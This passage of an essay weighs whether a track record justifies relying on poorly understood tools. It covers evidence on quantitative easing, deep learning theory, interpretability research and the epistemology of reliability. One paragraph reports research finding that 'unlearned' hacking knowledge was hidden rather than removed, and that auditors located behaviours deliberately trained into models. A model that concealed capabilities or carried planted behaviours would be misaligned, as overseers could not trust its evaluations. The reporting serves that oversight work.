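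Bernanke put more weight on a model by Ihrig and colleagues (2018), who estimated how yields respond to the bonds that the Fed holds and those that investors expect it to hold later. They concluded that all the programmes together had lowered the ten-year yield by more than 120 basis points by October 2014, and that about 100 basis points of that reduction remained at the end of 2015. They estimated that the first programme lowered the term premium, the extra return for holding long-term bonds, by 34 basis points at its launch, whereas Gagnon and colleagues had found a fall of 71 basis points over the eight days they studied. Both methods indicate that QE lowered long-term yields noticeably, but their estimates of the first programme's effect differ by a factor of two.

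### From yields to output and inflation

Event studies cannot show how many jobs QE saved, because employment figures come out only once a month and reflect decisions employers made for many reasons. Most researchers therefore rely on a statistical or theoretical model of the whole economy. Bernanke presumed that an economy responds to lower long-term yields much as it does to ordinary interest-rate cuts, because cheaper credit, higher wealth and a weaker currency all encourage spending. This assumption is reasonable, but in a deep slump, firms with idle factories may not want to borrow at any interest rate.

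Evidence from Japan suggests that quantitative easing can raise share prices as intended but have much less effect on investment. The Bank of Japan has bought bonds and also shares, the latter through funds that track a stock market index. *Bank of Japan Equity Purchases* (Charoenwong, Morck and Wiwattanakantang, 2021) measures the effect of the share purchases by using the fact that these funds hold more of some companies than of others. The purchases raised share prices, and companies responded by issuing more shares. On average, though, they kept the proceeds as cash and short-term securities instead of building new plant.

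Fed officials and economists have estimated that QE had a fairly large effect on jobs. John Williams, the San Francisco Fed president, calculated that asset purchases had cut unemployment by 1.5 percentage points by late 2012. Three Fed economists, Eric Engen, Thomas Laubach and David Reifschneider, estimated that QE had cut unemployment by about 1.25 points and raised inflation by about half a point.

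Bernanke's lecture gives a broader estimate of how much the new tools can do once a central bank can't cut its short-term rate any further. In his simulations on the Fed's main economic model, QE combined with promises about future interest rates could do about as much as another 3 percentage points of ordinary rate cuts. The estimate depends on the neutral rate, the short-term interest rate at which policy neither speeds up nor slows the economy. If the neutral rate is 3%, a central bank entering a recession can cut by about 3 points before it reaches zero, and past recessions have often needed more.

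He said this holds only if the neutral rate is at least 2 to 3%, and expected the new tools to fall short if it was lower. The figure also combines the effects of two tools, so it does not show what QE can do alone. Because it comes from a simulation, its accuracy depends on how well the model describes the way households and firms respond to lower yields. Policymakers can use the figure for planning if the earlier estimates are right, but it is not further evidence for those estimates.

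### Central banks as judges of their own policy

Williams, Bernanke and the Fed economists were all assessing a policy that their own institution had run. Brian Sack, who co-wrote the 2011 event study, managed the Fed's bond portfolio and was responsible for carrying out the purchases. They all knew the programmes better than almost anyone, but they also had reasons to hope that QE had worked.

*Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of QE's effects on output or inflation in the United States, Britain and the euro area, to see whether central bank staff and academics reached different results. About 60% of the studies' authors worked mainly for central banks. On average across the studies, QE's peak effects were a 1.57% rise in output and a 1.42% rise in the price level. Roughly 40% of the peak effect had faded by the end of the period each study covered.

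Central bank authors reported considerably larger effects. To compare programmes of different sizes, Fabo and colleagues also calculated the effect of purchases worth 1% of GDP.

| Effect at the peak | Average of all studies | Extra effect when all the authors are central bankers |
|---|---|---|
| Output, whole programme | 1.57% | 0.72 points |
| Output, per 1% of GDP bought | 0.24% | 0.15 points |
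| Price level, whole programme | 1.42% | 1.28 points |
| Price level, per 1% of GDP bought | 0.19% | 0.20 points |

The last column compares papers written entirely by central bankers with papers written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country studied, how many authors each paper had and how experienced they were. For prices, the gap between the two groups is about as large as the average effect. Because the average includes both groups, this does not mean that academics found no effect. All the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, meaning one that chance would rarely produce, while only half the academic papers did.

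Fabo and colleagues offered several explanations. Central bank economists may worry about promotion, and those who reported larger effects on output later had better careers. An estimate one standard deviation larger was associated with an advance of about half a rank, such as halfway from economist to senior economist. Managers may also influence what is published. Of 24 central banks that answered a survey, 38% said that management always reviewed research papers before release. Researchers at the German central bank, whose leaders publicly opposed QE, found smaller effects than academics did, although this result was statistically weak.

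Another, more innocent explanation is that people who believe policy can improve the economy may be more likely to join a central bank, and may then find evidence for their view more convincing. Central bankers were no more favourable to their own bank's programme than to a foreign one, which fits this explanation better than it fits loyalty to an employer. But few studies covered more than one country, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

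Academics have incentives too, because journals prefer striking results, and this should push academic estimates up. The comparison therefore shows that the two groups differ, but not which is closer to the truth.

Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, questioned Fabo and colleagues' use of ordinary regression, which gives great weight to extreme values. With methods that give those values less weight, they could no longer rule out that central bankers and academics reported the same effects on output and inflation. They did confirm that central bankers described their results in more positive language. Weale had a stake too, since he had sat on the Bank of England's rate-setting committee and one of his studies was among those with the largest effects.

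In a second paper called *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) defended the extreme estimates, comparing ignoring them to studying earthquakes while playing down the big ones. The studies with the largest effects had appeared in good journals, and Bernanke, Janet Yellen and other central bankers had cited them in speeches. Fabo and colleagues also measured the gap at different points in the range of estimates. For the peak effect on output, the gap was 0.77 percentage points near the bottom of the range and 1.87 near the top. It was positive throughout the range, but mostly not statistically significant.

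The earthquake comparison is imperfect because a large estimate, unlike a large earthquake, may be a mistake. Central bankers quoted these studies, so an error in them would matter, but that doesn't show the estimates are correct. Central bankers probably do report larger effects than academics, mainly because a few of their papers report very large ones. Academics also found, on average, that QE raised output, so the bias, if there is one, affects the estimated size of the effect more than the finding that QE had one.

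### The Bank of Japan's threshold

A different kind of study requires neither a choice of announcement days nor a model. *The Impact of Central Bank Stock Purchases* (Fukui and Yagasaki, 2026) uses the Bank of Japan's practice, from 2010, of buying shares mostly on days when the Tokyo stock market had fallen by more than a certain amount during the morning.

Suppose the threshold is a fall of 0.5%. On one day the market is down 0.51% at midday and the Bank buys. On another it is down 0.49% and the Bank does not. The two mornings were practically the same, and luck decided which side of the line each one fell on. If, over many such days, share prices do better in the afternoon when the Bank buys, the purchases are the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and the calculation is

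effect of a purchase = jump in share prices at the threshold ÷ jump in purchases at the threshold

With this method, the researcher only has to assume that days just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and does not need to know why purchases affect prices.

The Bank of Japan never published its rule, so Fukui and Yagasaki had to work out the thresholds. They divided 2010 to 2020 into periods, tried every threshold from a fall of 1% to no fall at all, and chose the one at which the probability of a purchase jumped most. The results matched newspaper reports, such as those of a "1% rule" in the early years. Crossing the threshold raised the probability of a purchase by 86 percentage points. They also checked that traders were not pushing the market past the threshold, which would have produced an unusually large number of mornings just beyond it. When they repeated the analysis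 with false thresholds, the effects generally disappeared.

The Bank made 668 purchases in this period, each typically worth about 0.01% of the stock market. Their effect changed after September 2016, when the Bank began to hold the ten-year government bond yield at about zero, a policy called yield curve control. The figures below are the estimated effects of a typical purchase, measured from late morning to 9 a.m. the next day. The standard errors in brackets show how uncertain each estimate is, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could well be due to chance.

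| | Before yield curve control | Under yield curve control |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | −0.17% (0.26) | +0.22% (0.11) |
| Ten-year government bond yield | +1.4 basis points (0.7) | 0.0 basis points (0.1) |

Fukui and Yagasaki found that before 2016, share prices rose on the afternoon of a purchase, but they could not detect any effect on share prices by the next morning. Bond yields went up. This was surprising because existing models of such purchases predicted higher share prices and no change in bond yields. Under yield curve control, the pattern reversed, and the rise in share prices lasted several days.

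Fukui and Yagasaki then built a model to explain their findings. In the model, when the central bank buys shares with new money, investors hold fewer shares and more money and bonds. They want a higher return to hold the extra bonds, so yields rise, which makes shares less attractive. Yield curve control prevents the rise in yields and therefore its effect on shares. This explanation may be wrong, but the measured effects would still stand, because they were measured without using the model.

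The comparison between the two periods is less reliable than the estimated effects within each, because yield curve control did not begin at a random time and other things may have changed around then. Fukui and Yagasaki looked separately at the year before and the year after it began and found the same pattern, but with large standard errors.

The design also measures only part of QE's effect. The Bank had already announced how much it would spend each year, so a purchase on a particular day told investors little about future policy. The study therefore misses any effect of the announcement, which could be most of a programme's effect. The daily effects also can't simply be added up. If each of 600 purchases had permanently raised share prices by 0.22%, prices would have nearly quadrupled, which is hardly believable. The study covers only shares over a few days, so it cannot show whether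 the Bank of Japan's far larger bond purchases raised output or inflation.

### A neural network estimate

Tänzer (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Central Bank Purchases of long-term Treasury Securities*, a working paper from Goethe University Frankfurt, used machine learning to measure the effects of QE. Economists often estimate these effects with a set of equations that forecast each economic variable from recent values of all of them. The equations are usually linear, so doubling the purchases doubles the estimated effect, and the estimate is the same for a boom as for a slump. A neural network can learn nonlinear patterns from the data, which Tänzer thought might suit a policy that central banks had introduced during a crisis and rarely used.

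Tänzer used monthly American data from 1990 to 2015 on six variables: the Fed's short-term rate, the ten-year yield, a measure of stress in corporate lending, inflation, growth in industrial production, and the amount of government bonds the Fed was expected to hold a year later. The network was small, with a single layer of units between its inputs and outputs. She trained it 30 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the smallest error. She then used it to estimate what would have happened without the purchases.

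The peak effects of all the Fed's programmes added up to 1.3 percentage points on growth and 0.6 points on inflation, which Tänzer described as near the low end of earlier estimates. Effects on yields were stronger than effects on the economy, and each programme had less effect than the one before as the crisis passed. Towards the end of the period, the estimated effect on the economy turned negative. The figures cover only purchases of government bonds, not the Fed's large purchases of mortgage bonds.

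The network mainly helps by allowing the effect to differ between good times and bad, but it cannot make up for missing data. The Fed's holdings changed little before 2009, so most of the 26 years of data provide no direct evidence about QE. Tänzer also chose the best of the 30 networks by its error on the training data, not on months held out from training. She penalised large weights, which reduces the risk that a network fits its training data too closely, but a test on new data would be more reassuring.

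The network's opacity matters most for Tänzer's finding that QE became weaker. She acknowledged that its weights have no economic meaning. She measured expected bond holdings using the Fed's announcements but not surveys of investors, so her measure included a programme only once the Fed announced it, even if investors had expected it for months. Later programmes could therefore look weak only because they were less of a surprise, which is Bernanke's objection to the event studies. A linear model fitted to the same data would have the same problem, but an economist could see from its equations how it treats the timing of purchases. With the network, the practical remedy is to retrain it on a measure that includes the surveys and check whether QE still appears to weaken.

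### How far the effects depend on conditions

Bernanke and Tänzer seem to disagree about whether QE becomes less effective as a crisis passes, but both may be right, because Bernanke's evidence concerns bond yields, while Tänzer's conclusion also concerns the economy. The same fall in yields could raise output more in a deep slump, when many people are out of work, than later, when firms are already busy. It could also raise output less in a slump if nobody wants to borrow. Studies of yields cannot settle this, and studies of output draw on only a handful of programmes.

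Premise 1 of the argument for reliance is well supported for yields, since large purchases lower them by enough to matter. Studies comparing one bond with another suggest that this holds in calm markets too, although panics may make the effect larger. Most researchers find a benefit for output and employment, but the size they estimate depends on their models and perhaps on who employs them. The evidence on inflation is weaker still, and the estimates of central bankers and academics differ by about as much as the effect they are trying to measure.

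The Japanese results suggest that the effect of a purchase can depend on the central bank's other policies. The same purchase of shares raised bond yields before September 2016, when the central bank decided to control those yields, and raised share prices afterwards. That decision would have made even a careful earlier estimate of the effect wrong.

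## What is and is not understood about machine learning

According to premise 2 of the argument for reliance, machine learning succeeds at many tasks although researchers have no settled account of why. But "why does it work?" can mean at least four things:

1. Why does training find weights that fit the examples?
2. Why does a network that fits its examples also do well on cases it never saw?
3. What does a particular trained network compute?
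4. What will it do in conditions unlike those of its training?

Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. An engineer could fully understand why training works and still not know whether a network that diagnoses pneumonia relies on the appearance of the lungs or on a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays.

### Why training finds good solutions

Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the earlier toy network, whose single weight should end up at 3, the loss forms one valley, so going downhill always leads to that value. With billions of weights, the loss could have many separate valleys, and training might get stuck in a shallow one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, writes that this has historically been one of the most common objections to deep learning.

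The objection became much weaker in 2018. Researchers trained the same network several times from different random weights and got different solutions. They found simple curved paths between these solutions along which the training loss stayed close to zero, although they had expected high loss everywhere between them. The solutions seem to lie in a single connected region of low loss. This has been observed in the networks people have tried, but it does not prove that training always succeeds.

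Theorists understand the effect of the step size in more detail. The toy network's loss, (2*w* − 6)², has a curvature (second derivative) of 8. Each training step multiplies *w* − 3 by 1 − 8*η*, where *η* is the step size. With the earlier step size of 0.05, each step shrinks the distance between *w* and 3 to 0.6 of its previous value. With a step size of 0.3, the multiplier is −1.4, so *w* goes from 1 to 5.8, then to −0.92, and gets further from 3 with every step. In general, training on a quadratic loss like this one diverges when the curvature exceeds 2/*η*.

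In 2021, Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature of real networks during training. It climbed to about 2/*η* and hovered there, while the loss kept falling over the long run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how theorists later explained this. When the curvature gets too high, the weights swing from side to side, and in a real network the swings push them towards a region where the curvature is lower. Equations based on this idea closely predict the path the weights take. Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why the curvature climbs in the first place in realistic networks.

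Theorists only partly understand how neural networks learn. They can solve some simplified networks exactly, and these learn the strongest patterns in the data before the weaker ones, as real networks often do. But theorists can't fully explain why the training methods engineers prefer for language models work better than plain gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its error.

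### Networks that memorise random labels

Statistical learning theory, which dates from around 1970, had an answer to the second question. The answer depends on a model class's *capacity*, which is roughly how flexibly its models can fit any set of examples. Curves with a hundred adjustable bends have a higher capacity than straight lines. If the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, a model's error in training will probably be close to its error on new cases from the same source. A lower capacity means fewer examples are needed.

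The reasoning is like a teacher's when a student gets full marks on past exam papers. The marks suggest that she understands the subject if she has a poor memory, but they are little evidence of it if she can memorise anything. Classical theory therefore recommended keeping models simple, or at least penalising complexity.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether large networks can memorise arbitrary data. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. They then trained it again after replacing every label with a random one, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". Because the new labels had no relation to the photographs, the network could fit them only by memorising them.

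| Labels | Accuracy on the training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Guessing would get about 10% of new images right. The network memorised the random labels perfectly, taking only modestly longer than it took to learn the true ones. Another network learned more than 95% of a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories. Networks even fitted pictures made of random dots.

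The two rows of the table describe the same network, trained in the same way. Its capacity was the same both times, so capacity cannot explain why it did well on new images once and failed the other time. The classical guarantee still holds, but for a network this flexible it only limits the error to at most 100%.

Engineers also use techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as penalising large weights. These techniques help networks generalise but are not the main reason networks do so. Zhang and colleagues had switched them off in the runs shown above, and switching on two of them raised the accuracy on new images only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

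When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted every training example, and its accuracy on new images declined gradually as the share of random labels grew. It seems to have memorised the wrong labels while also learning the real pattern, which classical theory gave little reason to expect.

### Double descent

Textbooks used to show a model's error on new cases as a U-shaped curve. As the model gets more weights, it first captures more of the real pattern and its error falls. Then it also begins to fit accidents of the training data, and its error rises. In 2019, Belkin and colleagues drew wide attention to the fact that if the model keeps growing, its error peaks at about the size where it can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Researchers call this *double descent*. Physicists had found it in simpler models thirty years earlier, but few people in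 machine learning knew of their work.

We can explain the second fall by asking which perfect fit training picks. When a model is only just big enough, there may be a single setting of the weights that fits all the examples, including their accidental quirks, and those weights can be extreme. A bigger model has many perfect fits. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the results. Its one training example has both inputs equal to 1, and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, or 101 and −99. On a new case with inputs 1 and 0, the first pair gives 1 and the second gives 101.

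If both weights start at zero, training always ends at 1 and 1, because every step changes them both by the same amount. More generally, in models that only multiply and add, training that starts from zero ends at whichever perfect fit has the smallest weights. Adding more weights lets the model fit the same data with smaller ones, so its answers on new cases become less extreme.

This explanation is nearly complete for such simple models. Researchers have also measured something similar in deep networks, where the training data tightly constrain fewer of the network's features during the second fall, even though the network has more weights. But deep networks don't simply end up with the smallest weights, and theorists disagree about what they end up with instead.

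### Wilson's case that there is less to explain

Wilson argues that random labels and double descent never required a new theory. He reproduces the first with a polynomial, the kind of curve that students meet at school, using powers of *x* up to the 150th. It has enough freedom to pass through almost any set of points. He then adds a penalty that grows with the power:

total loss = misfit + Σ *γ*^*j* × *w*ⱼ²

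Here *w*ⱼ is the weight on *x*^*j*, and *γ* is a number above one. If *γ* is 2, the penalty for a weight on *x*¹⁰ is 512 times the penalty for an equal weight on *x*. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, because that has the smallest penalty. When the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses the high powers despite their penalty and fits the noise. Like the network that Zhang and colleagues trained, it can memorise any data but does so only when no simpler fit works.

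He also points to a theorem, known in its basic form for decades, that takes account of how simple the chosen model is and ignores how many others were available. Suppose a trained network fits in a compressed file of *C* bits. Leaving out a small correction, with probability 1 − *δ*,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[ (*C* × ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n* ]

where *n* is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, a network that compresses to one kilobyte (8,000 bits) and makes no mistakes in training will, with 95% probability, get at most about 24% of new cases wrong. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories can't compress nearly so far, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits to store. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which is worthless, as it should be. So this theorem can tell the two rows of the table apart. Researchers have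 used a refined version on a real network with millions of weights, and proved that its error on the same kind of photographs was at most 16.6%.

This is a strong reply to the claim that no known theory fits the facts. However, the theorem applies to networks that are already trained and compressed, and does not explain why training produces networks that compress so well. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training method itself favours simple solutions. Wilson doubts that this is essential, citing an experiment in which researchers guessed weights at random until some fitted the training data. This is too slow to be practical, but the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as trained ones. Perhaps simple solutions outnumber the others. Wilson agrees that nobody knows exactly why larger networks compress better than small ones.

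*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, by the philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), accepts that classical theory justified a preference for simplicity, because it proved that simple *classes* of models generalise. Newer explanations refer to the simplicity of the *individual* model that training picks, for instance its small weights. The paper argues that no theorem connects such properties to success on new cases, and that calling them "simplicity" makes a large assumption look like a familiar principle.

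The compression theorem has a proof, so part of this objection does not apply to it. But the theorem holds for any way of encoding networks as files, as long as the encoding is fixed before anyone sees the data. It would hold even for an encoding that gave short files to bizarre networks and long files to sensible ones. The bound is useful only because networks that compress well under ordinary encodings also happen to fit real photographs and text. That fit depends on what real data is like as well as on the networks, and the theorem does not explain it.

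### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of data used to train it. For language models, which learn to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text, a common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/*D*^*b*

*L* is the loss on new text, which is high when the model gives a low probability to what comes next. *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of words and word pieces in the training text. Researchers estimate the other five numbers by training many small models and fitting the formula to the results.

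- *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Nobody can always predict the next word, because people could reasonably continue most sentences in several ways.
- *A*/*N*^*a* is the extra loss that comes from the model being too small. It shrinks as *N* grows, and the exponent *a* sets how fast.
- *B*/*D*^*b* is the extra loss that comes from having too little text.

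Suppose *E* is 1.7, *A* and *B* are both 400, and both exponents are one third. A model with 1 billion weights and 8 billion words of text has a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3. Making the model eight times bigger halves the middle term and lowers the loss to 2.1. Another eightfold increase lowers it only to 2.0, and no increase in size alone will get it below 1.9. These numbers are invented, but a company can use the same calculation to decide, before training, whether to spend its next million on a bigger model or on more text.

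The law describes a regularity but gives no mechanism. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows such a curve or what determines the exponents. Most explanations start from patterns in the data, such as a few common facts and many rare ones, but the network's design and the training method may matter too. No theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic models, so researchers have to measure them. The measured exponents, like the measured effects of QE on bond yields, are useful for planning, but without a mechanism it is hard to know how far beyond the measured range they will hold. Because *L* is an average over a great deal of text, a good forecast of the loss may not show whether the new model will be able to write a legal contract.

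### Whether a full theory is coming

Simon and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, predict that deep learning will get a proper scientific theory. They call it *learning mechanics*, because they expect it to resemble the branches of physics that describe how things move. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks have exact mathematical solutions.
- Networks often become easier to analyse if we imagine them as infinitely large, just as physicists treat a gas as if it had infinitely many particles. In one such limit the individual weights hardly change during training, and in another the network learns new features of the data. Which limit applies depends on the scale of its output.
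- Simple laws describe some overall quantities, such as the loss.
- Theorists can work out how certain settings, including the step size, should change as a network gets wider. Engineers can then find good settings on a small, cheap model and reuse them on a large one.
- Different systems often end up alike. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

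Despite this optimism, they admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning" and that engineers found most of their methods by trial and error. They also think the term "black box" misdescribes the difficulty of understanding networks, since researchers can record every weight, example and step of training, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like. They attribute the difficulty to complexity, because billions of weights influence one another in ways that are hard to summarise.

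They also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks are recent, that many more researchers now study them, and that other sciences took decades too. Another is that the models theorists can solve are far too primitive to shed light on a modern language model. They agree that a complete account of such a model is a long way off, but say that partial theories are already useful, as the rules for choosing the step size show. A third is that it would be better to study the data. They say that a theory of the data and a theory of the network are both needed, since a network's abilities depend on what there was to learn.

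A harder objection is that people care about what a model does, and a theory of weights is too fine-grained to show that. Simon and colleagues respond by comparing their own work to physics, research on the inner parts of trained networks to biology, and research on a model's abilities and goals to psychology. They think all three are necessary. This seems right, but it means that a finished learning mechanics might leave questions three and four largely open, just as a physicist who knows everything about atoms can't predict what a particular dog will do.

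Finally, they consider the view that their effort is pointless because AI will understand itself before people understand it. They expect the important advances to come from people working with AI. They also argue that people overseeing AI will need a theory they can follow themselves, and that argument holds even if the prediction about advances is wrong.

They list ten open problems that they expect such a theory to solve within a decade. One is whether networks prefer simple solutions, and in what exact sense. Wilson's explanation relies on an answer, so the two papers have more in common than their titles suggest. He thinks existing theory covers more than people realise, and they want to know how training produces the preference for simplicity that he describes.

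### What a particular trained network computes

Interpretability researchers examine a trained model's internal parts to try to find out what it computes. They started with neurons, the simple units that each produce one number. Some neurons responded to recognisable things, but one in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, examining neurons one at a time would reveal little, so many researchers instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into features that each correspond more closely to a single concept.

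Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original evidence for superposition in 2019, argued in October 2026 that he and others had misread it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

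He attributes the change to better tools and better network designs. Many of the jobs that seemed unrelated turn out to be related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the figures preliminary and warns that they depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. The 90% is therefore a rough estimate at best, since a researcher who defines a job loosely can find a common theme in almost any set of responses.

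In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in ways that rely less on judgement. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs they studied in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given a description, a separate model could tell a passage that would activate the neuron from a random passage with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong outputs with the outputs its description predicted. This repaired about 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

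Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They describe a neuron that responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it doesn't rule out a neuron doing unrelated jobs at different times. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent something related to the fact.

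The results agree with those of an earlier paper. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers can describe a model's activity with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. Together, these findings are strong evidence that people can understand at least some of what happens inside a language model. But a model has an enormous number of parts, and researchers could understand most of them without understanding how the whole model works.

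*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 freely available models, counting how many neurons each needed for every word or piece of a word when the loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. If 2–4% of the neurons needed in the largest model were unexplained, as in Cammarata's estimate for a different model, about 6,000 to 11,000 neurons that nobody understands would contribute to every word. The paper also reports that the model Tigges and colleagues studied needs about 12% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, once one counts a part that runs for every word. The group has not yet tested the claim that most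 neurons have one job.

A more basic worry is that researchers may find meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned the brain of a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had checked so many points in the brain that some matched by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that popular interpretability methods can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test every explanation against an explicit alternative and to state how uncertain it is. Experiments that switch neurons off and check a prediction, as the recent studies did, are less open to this mistake than descriptions of what a neuron seems to respond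 to, but the warning applies to some of them too.

### What it will do in new conditions

Theory helps least with the fourth question, whether a network will work on cases unlike its training examples. Statistical learning theory and the compression theorem both assume that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. If a hospital trained a network on adult patients and proved a limit on its errors, that limit would not apply to children. Networks do sometimes handle unfamiliar cases. Wilson mentions one that could judge the angle of a face turned by 60 degrees after seeing only faces at very different angles. But engineers have no theorem for predicting which changes a network will handle.

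Interpretability could show what a model can do before it does it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous knowledge about hacking. The models scored worse on questions about it, but with most of the unlearning methods tested, the knowledge appeared to be hidden rather than removed, and examining the neurons helped show how. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that purpose. All these models were open to inspection. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that outsiders can't check whether the same techniques work on the leading companies' private models.

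Premise 2 is still true, but for a different reason than in 2016. The main puzzle then was how a network that can memorise anything generalises at all, and researchers now have good partial answers. They can also say what most of the neurons in some large models do. Machine learning is still poorly understood mainly in the sense that nobody can work out from a large model's weights how it will behave in an untested situation. People deciding whether to rely on a model need that knowledge most, and for now they must get it largely from the model's track record.

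## Whether a good track record is enough reason to trust a tool

Anyone deciding whether to rely on a trained network can usually look at little besides how often it has been right. Under premise 3 of the argument for reliance, this measured success is good enough as long as people keep watching the tool and can adjust it. Philosophers, economists and doctors have argued over this principle for decades, mostly without QE or neural networks in mind.

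### Knowing without being able to explain

Most people can recognise a friend's face but cannot say how. Reliabilism, a family of theories about knowledge, explains why they still know who it is. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the best-known version in 1979. Wishful thinking fails his test because it often leads to false beliefs.

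The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes two senses of "reliable". A process can be reliable because it has usually been right, or because it would usually be right, even in cases that never came up. A clock that stopped at noon would have a perfect record if people had looked at it only at noon, but it would be useless for telling the time. A track record measures past success, but someone who uses a tool tomorrow needs to know how it would do then.

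One well-known objection to reliabilism also applies to judging tools. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence of it. Through his clairvoyance, Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, but most people feel that he isn't justified in holding it. Someone who trusts an untested tool is in Norman's position, even if the tool is excellent. A track record supplies the evidence that Norman lacks, so the case for relying on a track record does not require pure reliabilism.

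Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes her fuel gauge without ever checking it. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After a hundred readings she has counted a hundred successes but learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, because she would have counted any reading as a success. A central bank would make the same mistake if it judged QE with a model built on the assumption that QE works, and a hospital would make it if it scored a diagnostic network against diagnoses its doctors had made with the network's help.

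A third difficulty is that one tool has many success rates. In an invented example, a doctor and a neural network each diagnose the same 1,000 patients.

| | Network correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|
| 900 patients with the common form of a disease | 95% | 90% |
| 100 patients with a rare form | 60% | 80% |
| All 1,000 | 91.5% | 89% |

A neural network may be more reliable than a doctor overall but less reliable for patients with a rare form of a disease. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, argues that which one is more reliable can depend on whether they are compared across a whole population, a local community or a group of patients, and that often none of these is obviously the right level to use.

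### Friedman's falling ball

The economist Milton Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that the only relevant test of a theory is to compare its predictions with experience. Critics had complained that economic theory described firms as making calculations that no real businessman makes. Friedman replied that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the mathematics of moving balls and works out every angle, even though he does neither.

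Friedman was defending theories with unrealistic assumptions, which is different from defending a tool without a theory of how it works. A trained network is more like his billiard player than like the economist who predicts the player's shots. Still, if good predictions are enough to justify using a false theory, they are probably sometimes enough to justify using a network.

He attached an important condition. The distance in feet that an object falls in *t* seconds is

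*s* = ½ × 32 × *t*²

The formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts that a ball dropped from a 64-foot roof will land after two seconds, and it very nearly does. The formula is very inaccurate for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, which reaches its top speed long before it lands. Friedman concluded that a statement of the circumstances in which a formula works is "an essential part of the hypothesis". Likewise, the claims "QE lowers yields" and "this network detects pneumonia" are incomplete without a statement of when and where they hold.

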